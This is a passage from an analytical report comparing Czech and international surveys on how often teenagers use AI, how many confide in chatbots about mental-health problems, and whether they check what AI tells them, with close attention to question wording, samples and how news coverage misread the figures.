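| Jaron Bedrosova and colleagues | May–June 2025 | 9–17 | All pupils, according to the report | Any use in the past month | 100%, probably too high |
| STEM for Nekrachni, via Bate | Not established | 11–19 | Pupils surveyed | Used AI tools | 45% |
| Creative Dock and Elin.ai, via Brno Daily | Not established | Secondary school; exact ages not established | Students surveyed | At least weekly, for education | Almost 50% |
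| AI Kompas, via PulseAugur | Not established | Not established | Pupils | "Regularly", in free time | About 72% |
| Upper secondary study, via Masaryk University | Published March 2026 | Upper secondary | Not established | Daily | About 75% |
| CVVM | March–April 2026 | 15–29 | General public of that age | Daily | 45% |
| October 2026 survey | Reported October 2026 | Teenagers; exact ages not established | Not established | "Regularly" | 60% |

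### Design or growth

Growth in AI use does not explain the differences between the surveys, because the figure for "regular" use was almost 90 per cent in January 2025 and 60 per cent in October 2026. Official figures for AI use among 16- to 24-year-olds rose in the meantime, so the drop must come from how the surveys were designed. The most likely reason is that the Ipsos and Vodafone poll took a broad view of what counts as an AI tool.

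Growth in AI use better explains STEM's 45 per cent, assuming that survey is as old as it looks. It may also explain part of the gap between the 2025 surveys and Masaryk University's figure for daily use. Most older teenagers had already tried AI by 2025, so later growth must have come largely from more frequent use by existing users. The size of that increase is unclear, because none of these surveys repeats a question from an earlier one.

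A survey's age limits also affect its results. In the Brno survey, 15- to 17-year-olds were about 1.5 times as likely as 12- to 14-year-olds to have used AI to summarise or explain a text.

How researchers process the answers can also affect the results. The Brno researchers and the international network both published Czech results from this fieldwork, but the network's figures are lower: 39 per cent instead of 42 for writing essays, 19 instead of 22 for talking about worries, and 32 instead of 39 for summarising. The network left out the 17-year-olds, who were only about a tenth of the sample. For that alone to explain the gap in summarising, practically all of them would have had to tick that box. The two teams probably also differed in how they weighted the answers or handled missing ones.

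The surveys also differ in the purposes they count. Creative Dock and Elin.ai counted weekly use for education, so they would leave out a boy who talks to a chatbot about football every night but never about homework. AI Kompas would count him under free time. A survey of all AI use should find more regular users than one limited to either school or leisure, if "regularly" means the same in both.

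### Whether three-fifths is a high figure

For Czech teenagers in autumn 2026, 60 per cent is an ordinary figure and may even be low. About half of the general public used AI weekly that spring, and young people used it more. According to alphai.cz, 92 per cent of those under 29 in STEM's April 2026 poll of internet users used AI regularly or occasionally, compared with 35 per cent of those over 60. If the October pollster had counted everyone who used AI at least weekly, the figure for teenagers would probably have been well above 60 per cent, perhaps 70 or 80.

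A stricter threshold could explain the shortfall. If "regularly" meant daily, 60 per cent would be midway between CVVM's 45 per cent and Masaryk University's 75 per cent. The shortfall could also be because the sample included many 13-year-olds.

If 60 per cent of teenagers regularly use AI for anything at all, from chemistry homework to choosing a film, the figure is about what the earlier Czech surveys would suggest. It would be surprising only if it measured something narrower, such as regularly using AI as a friend. It would then be more than four times what the Olomouc team found in 2025, and growth alone would be a poor explanation for such a jump.

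## Czech surveys of confiding in AI about personal problems

The most specific Czech figures on confiding come from a survey of Prague pupils that newspapers reported on in September 2026. The city's social services centre (Centrum sociálních služeb Praha) has run the survey every autumn since 2016 to track drinking, smoking, bullying and mental health, and the latest round was the first to cover AI. The full results are in its *Mapování rizikového chování a duševního zdraví žáků v Praze* (2026).

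The centre approached every school in Prague for the survey, which was open to pupils aged 11 to 21. At the schools that agreed, pupils filled in the questionnaire online during lessons between 5 November and 8 December 2025, about nine months before newspapers reported the results. Of the 13,284 pupils who took part, the researchers removed 2,367 while cleaning the data. They weighted the answers of the remaining 10,917 to match Prague's pupils by age and sex. The sample could still be unusual in other ways, for example if schools already worried about mental health were more willing to join.

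### How often Prague pupils use AI

Blesk accurately reported that nine in ten Prague pupils use AI. About 11 per cent said they used tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini "exceptionally or not at all", and the rest used them at least occasionally. Because the lowest answer covers both rare users and non-users, the share who have ever used AI must be higher.

The survey also closely matches the October finding on regular use. According to Centrum sociálních služeb Praha's infographic, 60.3 per cent of pupils use AI at least several times a week. The full report has bars of 58.8, 59.6 and 60.3 per cent for girls, boys and all pupils, but the total has to lie between the other two, so 60.3 per cent is probably the figure for boys. Either way, about three-fifths of pupils used AI several times a week or more, which is a reasonable definition of "regularly". The match may still be a coincidence.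 The Prague results include nothing on whether pupils believe what AI tells them, so they can't be the source of the October finding on trust.

Age makes a large difference here too. In the centre's tables, about 48 per cent of the youngest group, aged 10 to 14, used AI several times a week or more, compared with 69 per cent of those aged 15 to 17. Only 29 per cent of the 15- to 17-year-olds used it every day. About three months after the Prague fieldwork ended, Masaryk University published a figure of three-quarters for daily use among upper secondary pupils. That looks too high, unless pupils in Prague use AI much less often than those in the rest of the country.

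### Turning to AI before a person

The "one in four" in the headlines comes from a single statement. Pupils said how often they had "turned first to AI, not to a person" when they were having a really hard time mentally.

| Answer | All | Girls | Boys | Ages 10–14 | Ages 15–17 | Ages 18+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.7% | 69.9% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| Once or twice | 16.5% | 19.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 17.2% | 16.6% |
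| Repeatedly, several times a year | 5.7% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Regularly, almost every week or day | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% |

So 24.3 per cent had done this at least once, but two-thirds of them had done it only once or twice. About one pupil in thirteen (7.8 per cent) did it repeatedly or regularly.

Blesk wrote that every fourth child turns to AI first when dealing with psychological problems, which wrongly suggests a habit. The newspaper may not be to blame, because the city's own infographic contains a worse version of the same mistake. It gives 24.3 per cent as the share who "repeatedly" turn to AI in distress, three times the true figure. It also says they turn to AI "instead of" a person, but the question was only about who came first, so a child who wrote to ChatGPT and then told her sister everything would still count.

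The 24.3 per cent may be too low in one respect, because it is a share of all pupils, including those who have never had a really hard time and presumably answered "never". The share who turned to AI first must be higher among pupils who have had a really hard time.

Thirty per cent of girls had turned to AI first, compared with 19 per cent of boys. This fits pupils' answers about where they currently needed help or information. Half of the girls chose coping with stress, compared with 22 per cent of the boys, and 31 per cent chose anxiety and depression, compared with 11 per cent of the boys.

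Age hardly mattered in the Prague survey. This is surprising because in the Brno survey by Jaron Bedrosova and colleagues, talking to AI about worries became much more common with age. The Brno question covered any worry, however small, while the Prague question was about whom pupils turn to first in bad moments. Perhaps older pupils discuss more everyday troubles with AI but are no more likely than younger ones to turn to it before people when things get serious.

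### Whether half of pupils have no one to talk to

In the survey, 50.6 per cent of Prague pupils said they had no adult at school they would confide in about a problem. Novinky.cz called AI a confessor and adviser to Prague's children because, it said, more than half of them have no one to share their problems with. But pupils who confide in a parent and not in any adult at school would also have answered no.

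The infographic was correct, but the newspaper left out the words "at school". The centre measured support from family and friends, but it published average scores, which don't show how many pupils have nobody at all.

The timing also weakens this explanation, because many pupils lacked a trusted adult at school before ChatGPT came out in 2022. In 2016, 54.7 per cent had no adult at school to confide in. The share fell to 40.4 per cent in 2019 and has stayed close to half since 2021. Having no such adult may still make a chatbot more appealing.

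Many pupils do distrust their teachers. More than half (54.3 per cent) would be afraid to tell them about a serious problem, and only 26.5 per cent thought their teachers cared how they felt. Pupils were more positive about how teachers would react if told, with 42 per cent expecting them to be sensitive about personal problems and 28 per cent expecting the opposite.

### The pupils who do it repeatedly

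The researchers compared the 7.8 per cent who had repeatedly or regularly turned to AI first with everyone else, including those who had done it once or twice.

| | Repeatedly or regularly turned to AI first | All other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Very low wellbeing | 36.8% | 18.4% |
| Symptoms of moderate or severe anxiety | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| Physical self-harm | 60.7% | 30.0% |
| No adult at school to confide in | 62.7% | 51.1% |

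The self-harm figures are high in both columns because the researchers used a broad definition, which includes cutting, pulling out hair and stopping wounds from healing.

These differences are large, but they result partly from the question. Only pupils who repeatedly have a really hard time can repeatedly turn to AI during one, so this group was bound to be unhappier than average, whatever effect chatbots have. The last row is more informative, and its gap is fairly small. More than a third of the pupils who repeatedly turned to AI first had an adult at school they could have gone to.

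Only about one in seven pupils with very low wellbeing repeatedly turned to AI first, based on the size of the two groups and their wellbeing scores. A school that tried to find troubled pupils by asking about chatbot use would therefore miss most of them.

Michal Kalman of Palacký University leads the Czech part of HBSC, an international study of schoolchildren's health, and sees a similar pattern nationally. *Třetina dospělých už řešila s AI svou psychickou krizi*, Brejlová's article on Lupa.cz, quotes his findings. Adolescents who use AI more often for emotional or personal matters have higher rates of depression, loneliness, bullying and problematic gaming, and are less satisfied with their lives. Kalman added that his team doesn't know which causes which.

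Centrum sociálních služeb Praha also estimated how many pupils use AI in a problematic way. A total of 8,594 pupils completed an 11-item questionnaire modelled on the criteria for gaming disorder, with statements such as "I gradually spend more and more time with AI". Each answer earned one to four points, so totals could range from 11 to 44. The centre placed the 8.1 per cent of pupils who scored 18 or more in a wider risk group.

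That percentage depends on a threshold of 18 points, which the researchers chose because pupils who repeatedly turned to AI first tended to score at least that much. Since the threshold is based on the assumption that turning to AI first is risky, the result isn't independent evidence that it is. The centre describes its thresholds as provisional. A stricter threshold of around 25 points lowers the figure to 2.2 per cent.

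Problematic social media use predicted a high score better than anything else the researchers measured, including depression and lack of support from friends. But all these factors together explained only 13.5 per cent of the variation in how heavily pupils relied on AI.

### Talking to AI like a friend

The same 8,594 pupils rated statements about their relationship with AI on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Adding the three levels of agreement gives these results:

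| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I share things from my private life with it | 18.2% |
| I talk to it as if it were a real friend | 16.8% |
| It helps me feel less lonely when I need someone to chat to | 11.7% |
| It makes me enjoy communicating with people more | 9.7% |
| It makes me feel less lonely, so I have less need to talk to people | 6.0% |

About half of these agreeing answers were only "rather agree". Few pupils thought AI made them enjoy communicating with people, and even fewer thought it reduced their need for people.

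A sixth statement was worded the other way round, saying that the pupil uses AI only as a tool and doesn't express feelings to it or expect it to understand. Only about half agreed, which is hard to reconcile with the large majorities who rejected the friend and private-life statements. Some pupils may have ticked "strongly disagree" for every statement without noticing that this one was reversed. If so, the other percentages are probably a little too low.

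The 16.8 per cent is about half the Olomouc figure for friendly chats. The two results are compatible, since people can more easily admit to joking with a chatbot now and then as they would with a friend than to talking to it "as if it were a real friend". Impuls almost certainly got its "third of children" in June 2026 from the Olomouc figure.

### The Brno research on psychological support

In an October 2026 interview with Impuls, *Chatbot není člověk, který by o vás měl skutečný zájem, varuje expertka* (2026), the psychologist Adéla Švestková described Masaryk University's findings from about 2,500 Czech children and adolescents. She said that roughly a fifth of the adolescents used chatbots to chat, confide or look for psychological help, and that the share rose with age.

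Her figures for each age group very probably come from the same data as the Brno part of EU Kids Online V, because they closely match its results on talking about worries. If so, the interview is not a second measurement. It is useful for what Švestková has learned about the reasons.

She doesn't think young people would rather confide in AI than in people, and sees no such trend in the data. Some told her team that they wrote to a chatbot late in the evening, when nobody close was available, and then talked to someone as soon as they could. She calls this use a "buffer". Topics ranged from school and small talk to serious psychological problems, but young people took a problem to a chatbot less often the more serious it was. Impuls' *Avatar místo rodiče* (2026), an interview with the family therapist Tereza Komárková, mentions relationship advice and "toxic" relationships among the topics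 children raise with AI.

The Prague figures mostly support Švestková's description of AI as a buffer. Three-quarters of pupils had never chosen AI over a person in a bad moment, and most of the rest had done so once or twice. Her description fits the remaining 8 per cent less well, particularly the 2 per cent who choose AI almost every week or day.

Another survey often mentioned alongside these adds little about confiding. Fišer (2026), in *Máma, táta, nebo chatbot?*, an article on the technology site SMARTmania.cz, reported that only 37 per cent of children rate communication with their parents about the phone positively, and that some take more sensitive problems to AI. The 37 per cent figure is only about conversations about the phone, so it does not show how many children feel able to tell their parents about a problem. The pollster and sample could not be established, and nothing connects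 the survey with EU Kids Online.

### How adults compare

Many Czech adults do this too. Brejlová reports that in the PAQ Research survey of 1,760 adults from the first half of 2026, 29.2 per cent had used generative AI in connection with their mental health in the previous 30 days. Among those aged 18 to 34, the figure was 51 per cent. If that group makes up a little over a fifth of Czech adults, the figure for older adults must be about 23 per cent.

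PAQ's 51 per cent is well above the roughly one third of 15- to 17-year-olds who discussed worries with AI in the Brno survey, but PAQ asked a broader question. People most often used AI to cope with stress, find information and understand their own difficulties, so someone who only looked up the symptoms of a panic attack could count. Švestková said a somewhat different study of young adults had found numbers similar to those for older teenagers. The share of people who discuss worries with AI may therefore level off at the end of the teenage years.

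PAQ's most alarming figures concern people's care and medication. Just under a third had at least sometimes used AI in place of professional care. AI had led 13.4 per cent to put off seeking professional help or not seek it at all, 10.9 per cent had received a recommendation from AI that contradicted their doctor or therapist, and 8.4 per cent had changed prescribed medication in connection with using AI.

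News reports disagree about who these people are a percentage of. Brejlová gives the first figure as a share of users and lists the others straight after it, while Týden.cz calls the 13 per cent a share of "respondents". The difference is large:

| | If the base is recent users | If the base is all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Put off or did not seek help | 3.9% of adults | 13.4% of adults |
| Changed prescribed medication | 2.5% of adults | 8.4% of adults |

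The 8.4 per cent who changed their medication is more likely a share of recent users than of all adults. If it were a share of all adults, it would equal 29 per cent of everyone who had recently used AI for their mental health, and many of those users presumably take no medication. As a share of recent users, it is about 43 people in the sample, enough to show that such cases exist but too few to measure precisely how common they are. The result is still worrying, since stopping some psychiatric drugs abruptly can be dangerous.

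The headline of Brejlová's article has the same kind of problem. In the headline, a third of adults have already used AI to deal with a psychological crisis, but in the text the figure is almost a third of users, which would be closer to one in ten adults.

No published survey has asked Czech teenagers equivalent follow-up questions. A 15-year-old usually can't arrange therapy without a parent, so "used AI instead of professional care" would mean something different at that age. It might describe a pupil who never told anyone she needed care.

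### Why teenagers confide, and what experts object to

The Czech sources largely agree on why young people confide in chatbots. Most of the experts' objections are to the same features that attract young people.

A chatbot's first advantage is that it's available even at one in the morning, and it doesn't get tired of hearing about the same break-up. Švestková accepts that this helps in an acute moment, but worries about its effect on young people's expectations. Chatbots often communicate more skilfully than most people and ask good reflective questions, so friends who interrupt or change the subject may come to seem like poor listeners. She sees the danger as starting when the chatbot becomes a young person's main contact. Her fear is plausible, but the surveys described here questioned teenagers at only one point in time, so they can't show whether this happens.

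Teenagers also told her team that a chatbot doesn't judge. They feared that a person might ridicule the problem, play it down or tell others about it. Some pupils in the Olomouc survey gave the same reason for feeling safe with AI. Švestková objects that a friendly tone can give the impression that someone cares, when the chatbot has no real interest in the user. Kamil Kopecký of Palacký University puts more of the responsibility on adults. He told Impuls that children who have no safe space for such conversations with people look for it elsewhere.

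Privacy is a more complicated reason, because it covers two risks. Classmates won't find out from a chatbot, which is probably what most 14-year-olds care about. But the conversation goes to a company, and only a minority of pupils in the Brno survey trusted companies with their data. Prime Minister Babiš also called for privacy protection at the October conference on AI and mental health.

The last reason is a shortage of professional help. Tomáš Kašpárek, who chairs the Czech psychiatric society, said that the number of people under 20 treated in psychiatric outpatient clinics rose by more than 60 per cent between 2010 and 2024. Acute psychiatric admissions of people aged up to 19 have more than doubled over the past ten years. According to Týden.cz, Protopopová, the mental health commissioner, told the conference that the shortage is only part of the explanation and that people also choose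 AI because it is more anonymous and comfortable.

Švestková says chatbots cannot yet replace a psychologist. She says that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Gemini look very professional and can manage some basic techniques, including relaxation exercises. She instead recommends asking a chatbot for help with putting the problem into words and planning how to tell an adult. A teenager who does that has confided in AI and may go on to confide in a person, but most surveys would count her the same as one who confided only in the chatbot.

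### The government's plan

The Czech government presented its response at the same October conference, which the Office of the Government and the health ministry organised. Health minister Adam Vojtěch ruled out a ban. His ministry is planning recommendations on how to use AI when dealing with psychological difficulties and how to recognise its limits and risky answers. Vojtěch also said professionals should assume patients are discussing their problems with AI and should ask them about it.

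AI also appears in the updated national action plan for mental health for 2026 to 2030. Protopopová said the plan has a new goal of developing and checking therapeutic tools, including digital ones. That may eventually produce better options, but the goal concerns products made for therapy, while the Prague pupils answered questions about tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Guidance for users affects those chatbots only indirectly. Petr Winkler, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said specialists are also trying to influence the companies that run them.

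Protopopová argued that support for children has to go where they already are, including the digital world. It is not yet clear whether the recommendations will have a version for teenagers or whether schools will help distribute them. The Prague results suggest that a leaflet handed out by a teacher might meet some resistance.

The project is due to end in 2028. A pupil who filled in the Prague questionnaire at 15 will be 17 or 18 by then. Winkler denied that the guidance comes too late and said it will change with the technology and people's experience of it.

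## Surveys of teenagers in other countries

Czech teenagers use AI about as often as teenagers in Germany, Austria and the United States. They may be slightly more likely than the average European child to talk to it about their worries, though a flaw in the Czech data could explain the difference. Results from two surveys of the same country often differ more than results from different countries, so the figures depend at least as much on what each survey asked as on the teenagers' nationality.

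### Regular use

The closest match for the October wording is a German youth survey by the health insurer Barmer, which has "regularly" as a category. In 2025, 48 per cent of young people used AI daily or regularly, 28 per cent occasionally and 16 per cent only now and then, while 6 per cent had never used it. Daily or regular use was 19 per cent in 2023 and 32 per cent in 2024. Another rise of 13 to 16 points, as in the previous two years, would take the figure to between 61 and 64 per cent in 2026, very near the Czech three-fifths.

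Barmer also divides young people into groups by background and outlook. In the "precarious" group, who have had a difficult start in life, 26 per cent used AI daily or regularly, compared with 55 per cent of the "expeditive" group, who are ambitious and keen on new things. If Czech teenagers differ in the same way, a sample with too many grammar-school pupils would make regular use look more common than it is.

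JIM, the best-known German study of teenagers and media, surveys 12- to 19-year-olds every year. Glöckler, Feierabend and colleagues (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, report that half of the 1,200 respondents in the 2025 round used ChatGPT daily or several times a week, and 14 per cent never used it. Gemini was second, with 12 per cent using it that often. In the Prague survey, about 60 per cent used AI that often in late 2025, but that figure covers every AI tool, so the real gap is probably smaller than ten points.

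JIM's 2026 round surveyed another 1,200 German-speaking people between 27 May and 6 July. According to EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026), 92 per cent had used AI at least occasionally. Three-quarters of those users, or 69 per cent of all respondents, had used it for homework or learning. The press release *JIM-Studie 2026 veröffentlicht* (bildungsklick, 2026) adds that 47 per cent regularly use AI to look for information, up eight percentage points. The share who regularly use AI for any purpose must be at least 47 per cent, and is probably higher, since some teenagers will use it mainly for homework or chatting.

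A third German survey gives a much lower figure. DAK-Gesundheit (2026), another health insurer, worked with Hamburg's university hospital to survey about 1,000 pairs of parents and children in 2025. Just over a quarter of the children used AI several times a week, about half the share JIM found for ChatGPT alone. DAK's sample probably includes more young children. Among those aged 15 and over, more than half used AI at least weekly. Some teenagers may also have under-reported their use because a parent was taking part too.

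Surveys agree much more closely on daily use. In Austria, 24 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds use ChatGPT every day, rising to 30 per cent among the older ones (Kaiser-Müller, *Neue Studie*, 2026). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots, and about three in ten use them daily. The Prague figure for 15- to 17-year-olds was 29 per cent. Masaryk University's figure for daily use among upper secondary pupils, three-quarters, is well above the foreign figures as well as the Prague one.

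| Survey | When | Ages | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Barmer | 2025 | Young people | Daily or "regularly" | 48% |
| Germany, JIM, via Glöckler and colleagues | 2025 | 12–19 | ChatGPT, several times a week or more | 50% |
| Germany, DAK-Gesundheit | 2025 | Children and teenagers | AI, several times a week | Over 25% |
| Austria, via Kaiser-Müller | Published 2026 | 11–17 | ChatGPT, several times a week or more | Over 40% |
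| United States, McClain and colleagues | September–October 2025 | 13–17 | Chatbots, daily | About 30% |
| Prague | November–December 2025 | 11–21 | AI, several times a week or more | About 60% |
| Czech October survey | Reported October 2026 | Teenagers | "Regularly" | 60% |

EconoTimes reports that 46 per cent of students in OECD countries used chatbots for learning at least once a week, according to the 2025 round of PISA, the international school tests for 15-year-olds. That is close to the "almost half" of Czech secondary school students in the Creative Dock and Elin.ai study.

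In its full comparative study of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16, EU Kids Online (2026) reports that around two-thirds regularly use AI tools. The network's first report on the survey gave a similar figure, 72 per cent, for use in the past month. "Regularly" may therefore mean little more than "in the past month", so the two-thirds figure may not be directly comparable with the Czech survey.

All these numbers will date quickly. In Switzerland, two-thirds of 12- to 19-year-olds now use generative AI for research, up from less than a quarter two years earlier (Hagen 2026, *Studie*). A foreign survey from spring 2025 is therefore a poor comparison for a Czech one from autumn 2026, even if the questions match.

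### Two American censuses

Common Sense Media published two surveys in 2026 that it calls censuses, although each covered only about 1,200 Americans aged 9 to 17. The first, on AI, found that 86 per cent "use or interact with" AI platforms and nearly one in four do so every day, according to *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026), an article for the online-safety organisation ConnectSafely.

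The second, published in October, was about screen media in general. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a Youth AI Safety Institute article by Common Sense's director of research, reports that 65 per cent had ever used AI in their free time. The same organisation's two figures for the same age group are therefore 21 points apart. The free-time question leaves out children who use AI only at school, while "interact with" could include reading an AI summary above search results.

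Among teenagers, 77 per cent had used AI in their free time and 47 per cent did so at least weekly. The Czech figure of 60 per cent is higher than the 47 per cent here, but presumably includes schoolwork.

In the October census, only 11 per cent of teenage users said they enjoy AI "a lot", and AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen medium in the survey. When asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 4 per cent of young people chose ChatGPT, while 32 per cent of teenagers chose YouTube. Few teenagers, then, seem to be as attached to a chatbot as the word "companion" suggests. In the earlier census, however, 20 per cent of users, and 42 per cent of daily users, said they would find it difficult to give up AI for a month.

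### How the wording changes the share who confide

The share of young people who use AI for something like confiding ranges from 5 to more than 40 per cent, depending on the question.

| What the survey counted | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for companionship | Young people in the EU, 2026 | 5% |
| Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | Americans aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | 12% |
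| Talked to AI about worries and got advice in the past month | Children aged 9–16 in 17 European countries, 2025 | 15% |
| Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | Americans aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | 16% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | Americans aged 9–17, published July 2026 | 37% |
| Seeing chatbots as an adviser | Germans aged 12–19, summer 2026 | Over 40%, depending on age |

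The lowest figure for companionship, about 5 per cent as reported by young people, comes from a Common Sense Media survey on AI across the European Union, listed by the Lisbon Council (2026), a Brussels think tank. A girl who asks ChatGPT how to make up with her sister may not call that companionship. Parents put the figure at 20 per cent. They may be thinking of news stories about chatbot friends, or their children may be reluctant to admit to having one. However, parents underestimated searching for information, which 56 per cent of young people did but only 39 per cent of parents named as a main activity.

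The two American figures for personal problems, 12 and 37 per cent, are harder to reconcile. Pew asked about "emotional support or advice", which suggests a teenager in some distress. The census covered discussing feelings or personal problems, which is much broader and could include complaining about a maths teacher. The 37 per cent may also be a share of AI users rather than of all children, since Gallagher gives some of the census figures that way. If so, it amounts to about 32 per cent of all the children surveyed. The census was published some nine months after Pew's fieldwork, so growth in use may account for part of the gap. But the census also included 9- to 12-year-olds, who would normally lower the figure.

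Pew's "ever" figure is lower than the European figure for the past month, even though it covers a longer period, so the difference in time period does not explain the gap. More American teenagers would probably have said yes if Pew had asked about "worries".

The highest figure comes from a question about how teenagers see chatbots, not how they use them. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Als Lernhilfe oder Freundin* (2026), more than 80 per cent of the JIM respondents regard chatbots as a search engine, and more than 40 per cent, depending on age, also see them as an adviser. Some see them as a friend, partner or therapist. The adviser figure does not measure confiding, because advice can be about which laptop to buy, but according to the JIM press release, teenagers do take personal worries and health questions to AI.

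Reports can also make confiding look more common by combining it with other uses. Chatterjee (2026) wrote in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR on 28 October, that four out of five teenagers use chatbots "for schoolwork and emotional support". A reader could conclude that four in five get emotional support, which would be more than six times Pew's figure from a year earlier. The figure probably comes from Common Sense's October census, which came out the day before and which Chatterjee also covered. In that census, 77 per cent of teenagers, or roughly four in five, had ever used AI in their free time, for any purpose.

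Surveys about whom young people would turn to first are closer to the Prague question. In the first Common Sense census, 12 per cent of users, and 27 per cent of daily users, said they would ask a chatbot for health advice before a parent, teacher or other trusted adult. In Prague, 24 per cent of pupils had turned to AI before a person at least once during a really hard time. The American question was about health and what children would do, not what they had done, so the two results can't be ranked, but both suggest that a minority of young people put AI first.

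### Trust and loneliness in Slovakia

A Slovak survey is closest in subject to the October one because it covers both trusting AI and confiding in it. IPčko, which runs a crisis line, surveyed 712 people aged 15 to 30. Teraz.sk's *IPčko* (2026), a news agency report from 30 July, carries the headline that young people trust AI's advice.

The next day, ta3 aired an interview with the IPčko psychologist Marianna Heřmánková, *Náhrada za kamarátov* (2026). According to the interview, the data do not support fears that AI will completely replace human relationships or professional help, because students see chatbots more as a practical tool for learning. But in some situations, mainly when they feel lonely, they trust AI more than their own friends.

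IPčko's reassurance is reasonable but limited, because complete replacement is an extreme outcome and a student who uses ChatGPT mainly for biology homework can still write to it on a bad night. How many young people are lonely and how often they turn to a chatbot when they are matter more for confiding, but the published accounts give no percentages for this. In EU Kids Online's interviews with 244 young people in 15 countries, some also described turning to chatbots when they were lonely, worried or emotionally vulnerable.

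IPčko's results also call for caution because many of its respondents may have been adults. In February 2026, one in five American adults under 30 said they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Pew had found 12 per cent among teenagers a few months earlier. If Slovaks are similar, a survey that includes people up to age 30 will find more confiding than one of teenagers alone. PAQ's figure for Czechs aged 18 to 34 was far higher, at 51 per cent, but PAQ asked a much broader question.

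### The same question in 17 countries

EU Kids Online asked children in 17 countries whether they had talked to AI about their worries and got advice in the past month. Comparing answers to an identical question is the best way to find out whether Czech teenagers stand out. The table shows a selection of countries. The last column is the first figure divided by the second, to allow for differences in how common AI use is.

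| Country | Talked to AI about worries | Used AI at all | Share of users who talked about worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 24% | 89% | 27% |
| Portugal | 23% | 85% | 27% |
| Serbia | 23% | 88% | 26% |
| Czechia | 19% | 100%, probably too high | Uncertain |
| Slovakia | 17% | 79% | 22% |
| Poland | 16% | 78% | 21% |
| 17-country average | 15% | 72% | 21% |
| Austria | 14% | 94% | 15% |
| Norway | 7% | 59% | 12% |
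| Ireland | 3% | 40% | 8% |

Czechia appears to rank fourth of the 17, four percentage points above the average and two above Slovakia. These gaps are modest, given that the figures range from 3 to 24 per cent. The network concludes that AI is not yet a dominant source of personal or emotional support for most children.

Even this lead depends on why every Czech child appears as an AI user. Non-users probably ticked "something else", in which case the 19 per cent is correct for all Czech children. If 79 per cent of them actually used AI, as in Slovakia, that equals 24 per cent of users, somewhat above average. But if the analysts left non-users out, the 19 per cent covers only users, and the same assumption gives about 15 per cent of all Czech children, which is the European average.

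Differences in age have the opposite effect. Children aged 9 and 10 made up 21 per cent of the Czech sample, compared with 11 per cent of the European sample and 2 per cent of the Serbian one. Several countries struggled to reach the youngest pupils because head teachers feared that parents would complain about some of the questions. Younger children talk to AI about worries much less, so a Czech sample with the average age mix would probably have scored about one point higher.

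The date of the fieldwork also affects the ranking. Czech pupils answered in May and June 2025, while the survey as a whole ran from April to November. Because AI use was growing fast, a country that surveyed its children in the autumn was likely to rank higher than if it had done so in the spring.

Czech children were close to average in most of their other uses of AI. They were a little above average for writing essays (39 per cent against 33), slightly below it for summarising texts (32 against 35), and almost level for recommendations on what to watch or buy (26 against 25). The clearest difference among the named purposes was in making images and videos (22 against 16). Similar shares trusted companies to protect their privacy, at 28 per cent in the Czech survey and 30 per cent across Europe in the full comparative study.

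## Whether teenagers check what AI tells them, and how often it is wrong

If the vast majority of Czech teenagers trust AI without reservation, they are much more trusting than young adults in Britain. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. The British research measured complete trust, but the comparison is rough because it covered adults, asked only about summaries and came out a year earlier.

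People who have doubts about AI may still use its answers without checking them, so surveys about checking are a separate test of the October finding.

### What teenagers say about checking

The most reassuring figures come from a survey of more than 6,000 British teenagers by Google and the youth consultancy Livity. *The Future Report* (2026) dates its launch to 10 June. The results were in the news again in November, when Google published more commentary by outside experts.

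According to Google's *Guiding the AI generation*, a guest post about the survey, 77 per cent of the teenagers always or often think about whether information is trustworthy "when using the internet or AI for learning". Google's own summary gives 76 per cent. The question covers websites and videos as well as chatbots, so a teenager who distrusts health videos but believes everything Gemini writes could honestly answer "always". A press report, *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026), left out both AI and learning, saying that 77 per cent stop to consider whether what they find online can be trusted.

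A third of 13- to 15-year-olds said they always consider trustworthiness, compared with 52 per cent of 16- to 18-year-olds. The guest post uses "verifying" instead of "considering" for the older group, although both figures seem to come from the same question. The difference matters because a pupil can consider an answer by rereading it and deciding that it sounds right, while verifying it takes a second source. If the question was the same and the two age groups are about the same size, about 43 per cent of all respondents answered "always" and another 34 per cent "often".

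Google has an interest in these results. It makes Gemini and owns YouTube, and it published the survey while Britain was debating whether to ban under-16s from social media. Results that show teenagers as thoughtful and sceptical suit a company facing that kind of law, and Google chose which results to put first. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and the guest post itself calls for stronger regulation of harmful design.

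Australian research is less flattering, and part of it tests what young people know instead of asking them to describe themselves. Researchers from three universities surveyed 1,027 people aged 10 to 17. More than a third "often" or "sometimes" ask tools such as ChatGPT about the news, about the same share as use news websites and apps, according to Western Sydney University's *Young Australians are getting news from AI as often as news websites*. Only 9 per cent had got news from AI the day before, even counting the AI summaries above search results.

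ThePrint's *Young Australians get news from AI* (2026) reports that about 47 per cent of young Australians felt confident that they could tell fact from fiction online. When they weren't sure whether a story was true, 31 per cent discussed it with someone they trusted. Only 19 per cent checked who had posted or created a story.

The survey also included a question about how to check whether an image is genuine. More than half of the confident group couldn't identify the right method, according to Dolejš's article *Mladí lidé začínají spoléhat na zprávy generované umělou inteligencí* on the Czech site Computertrends. Teenagers who say they can tell when AI is wrong may therefore be mistaken about that too.

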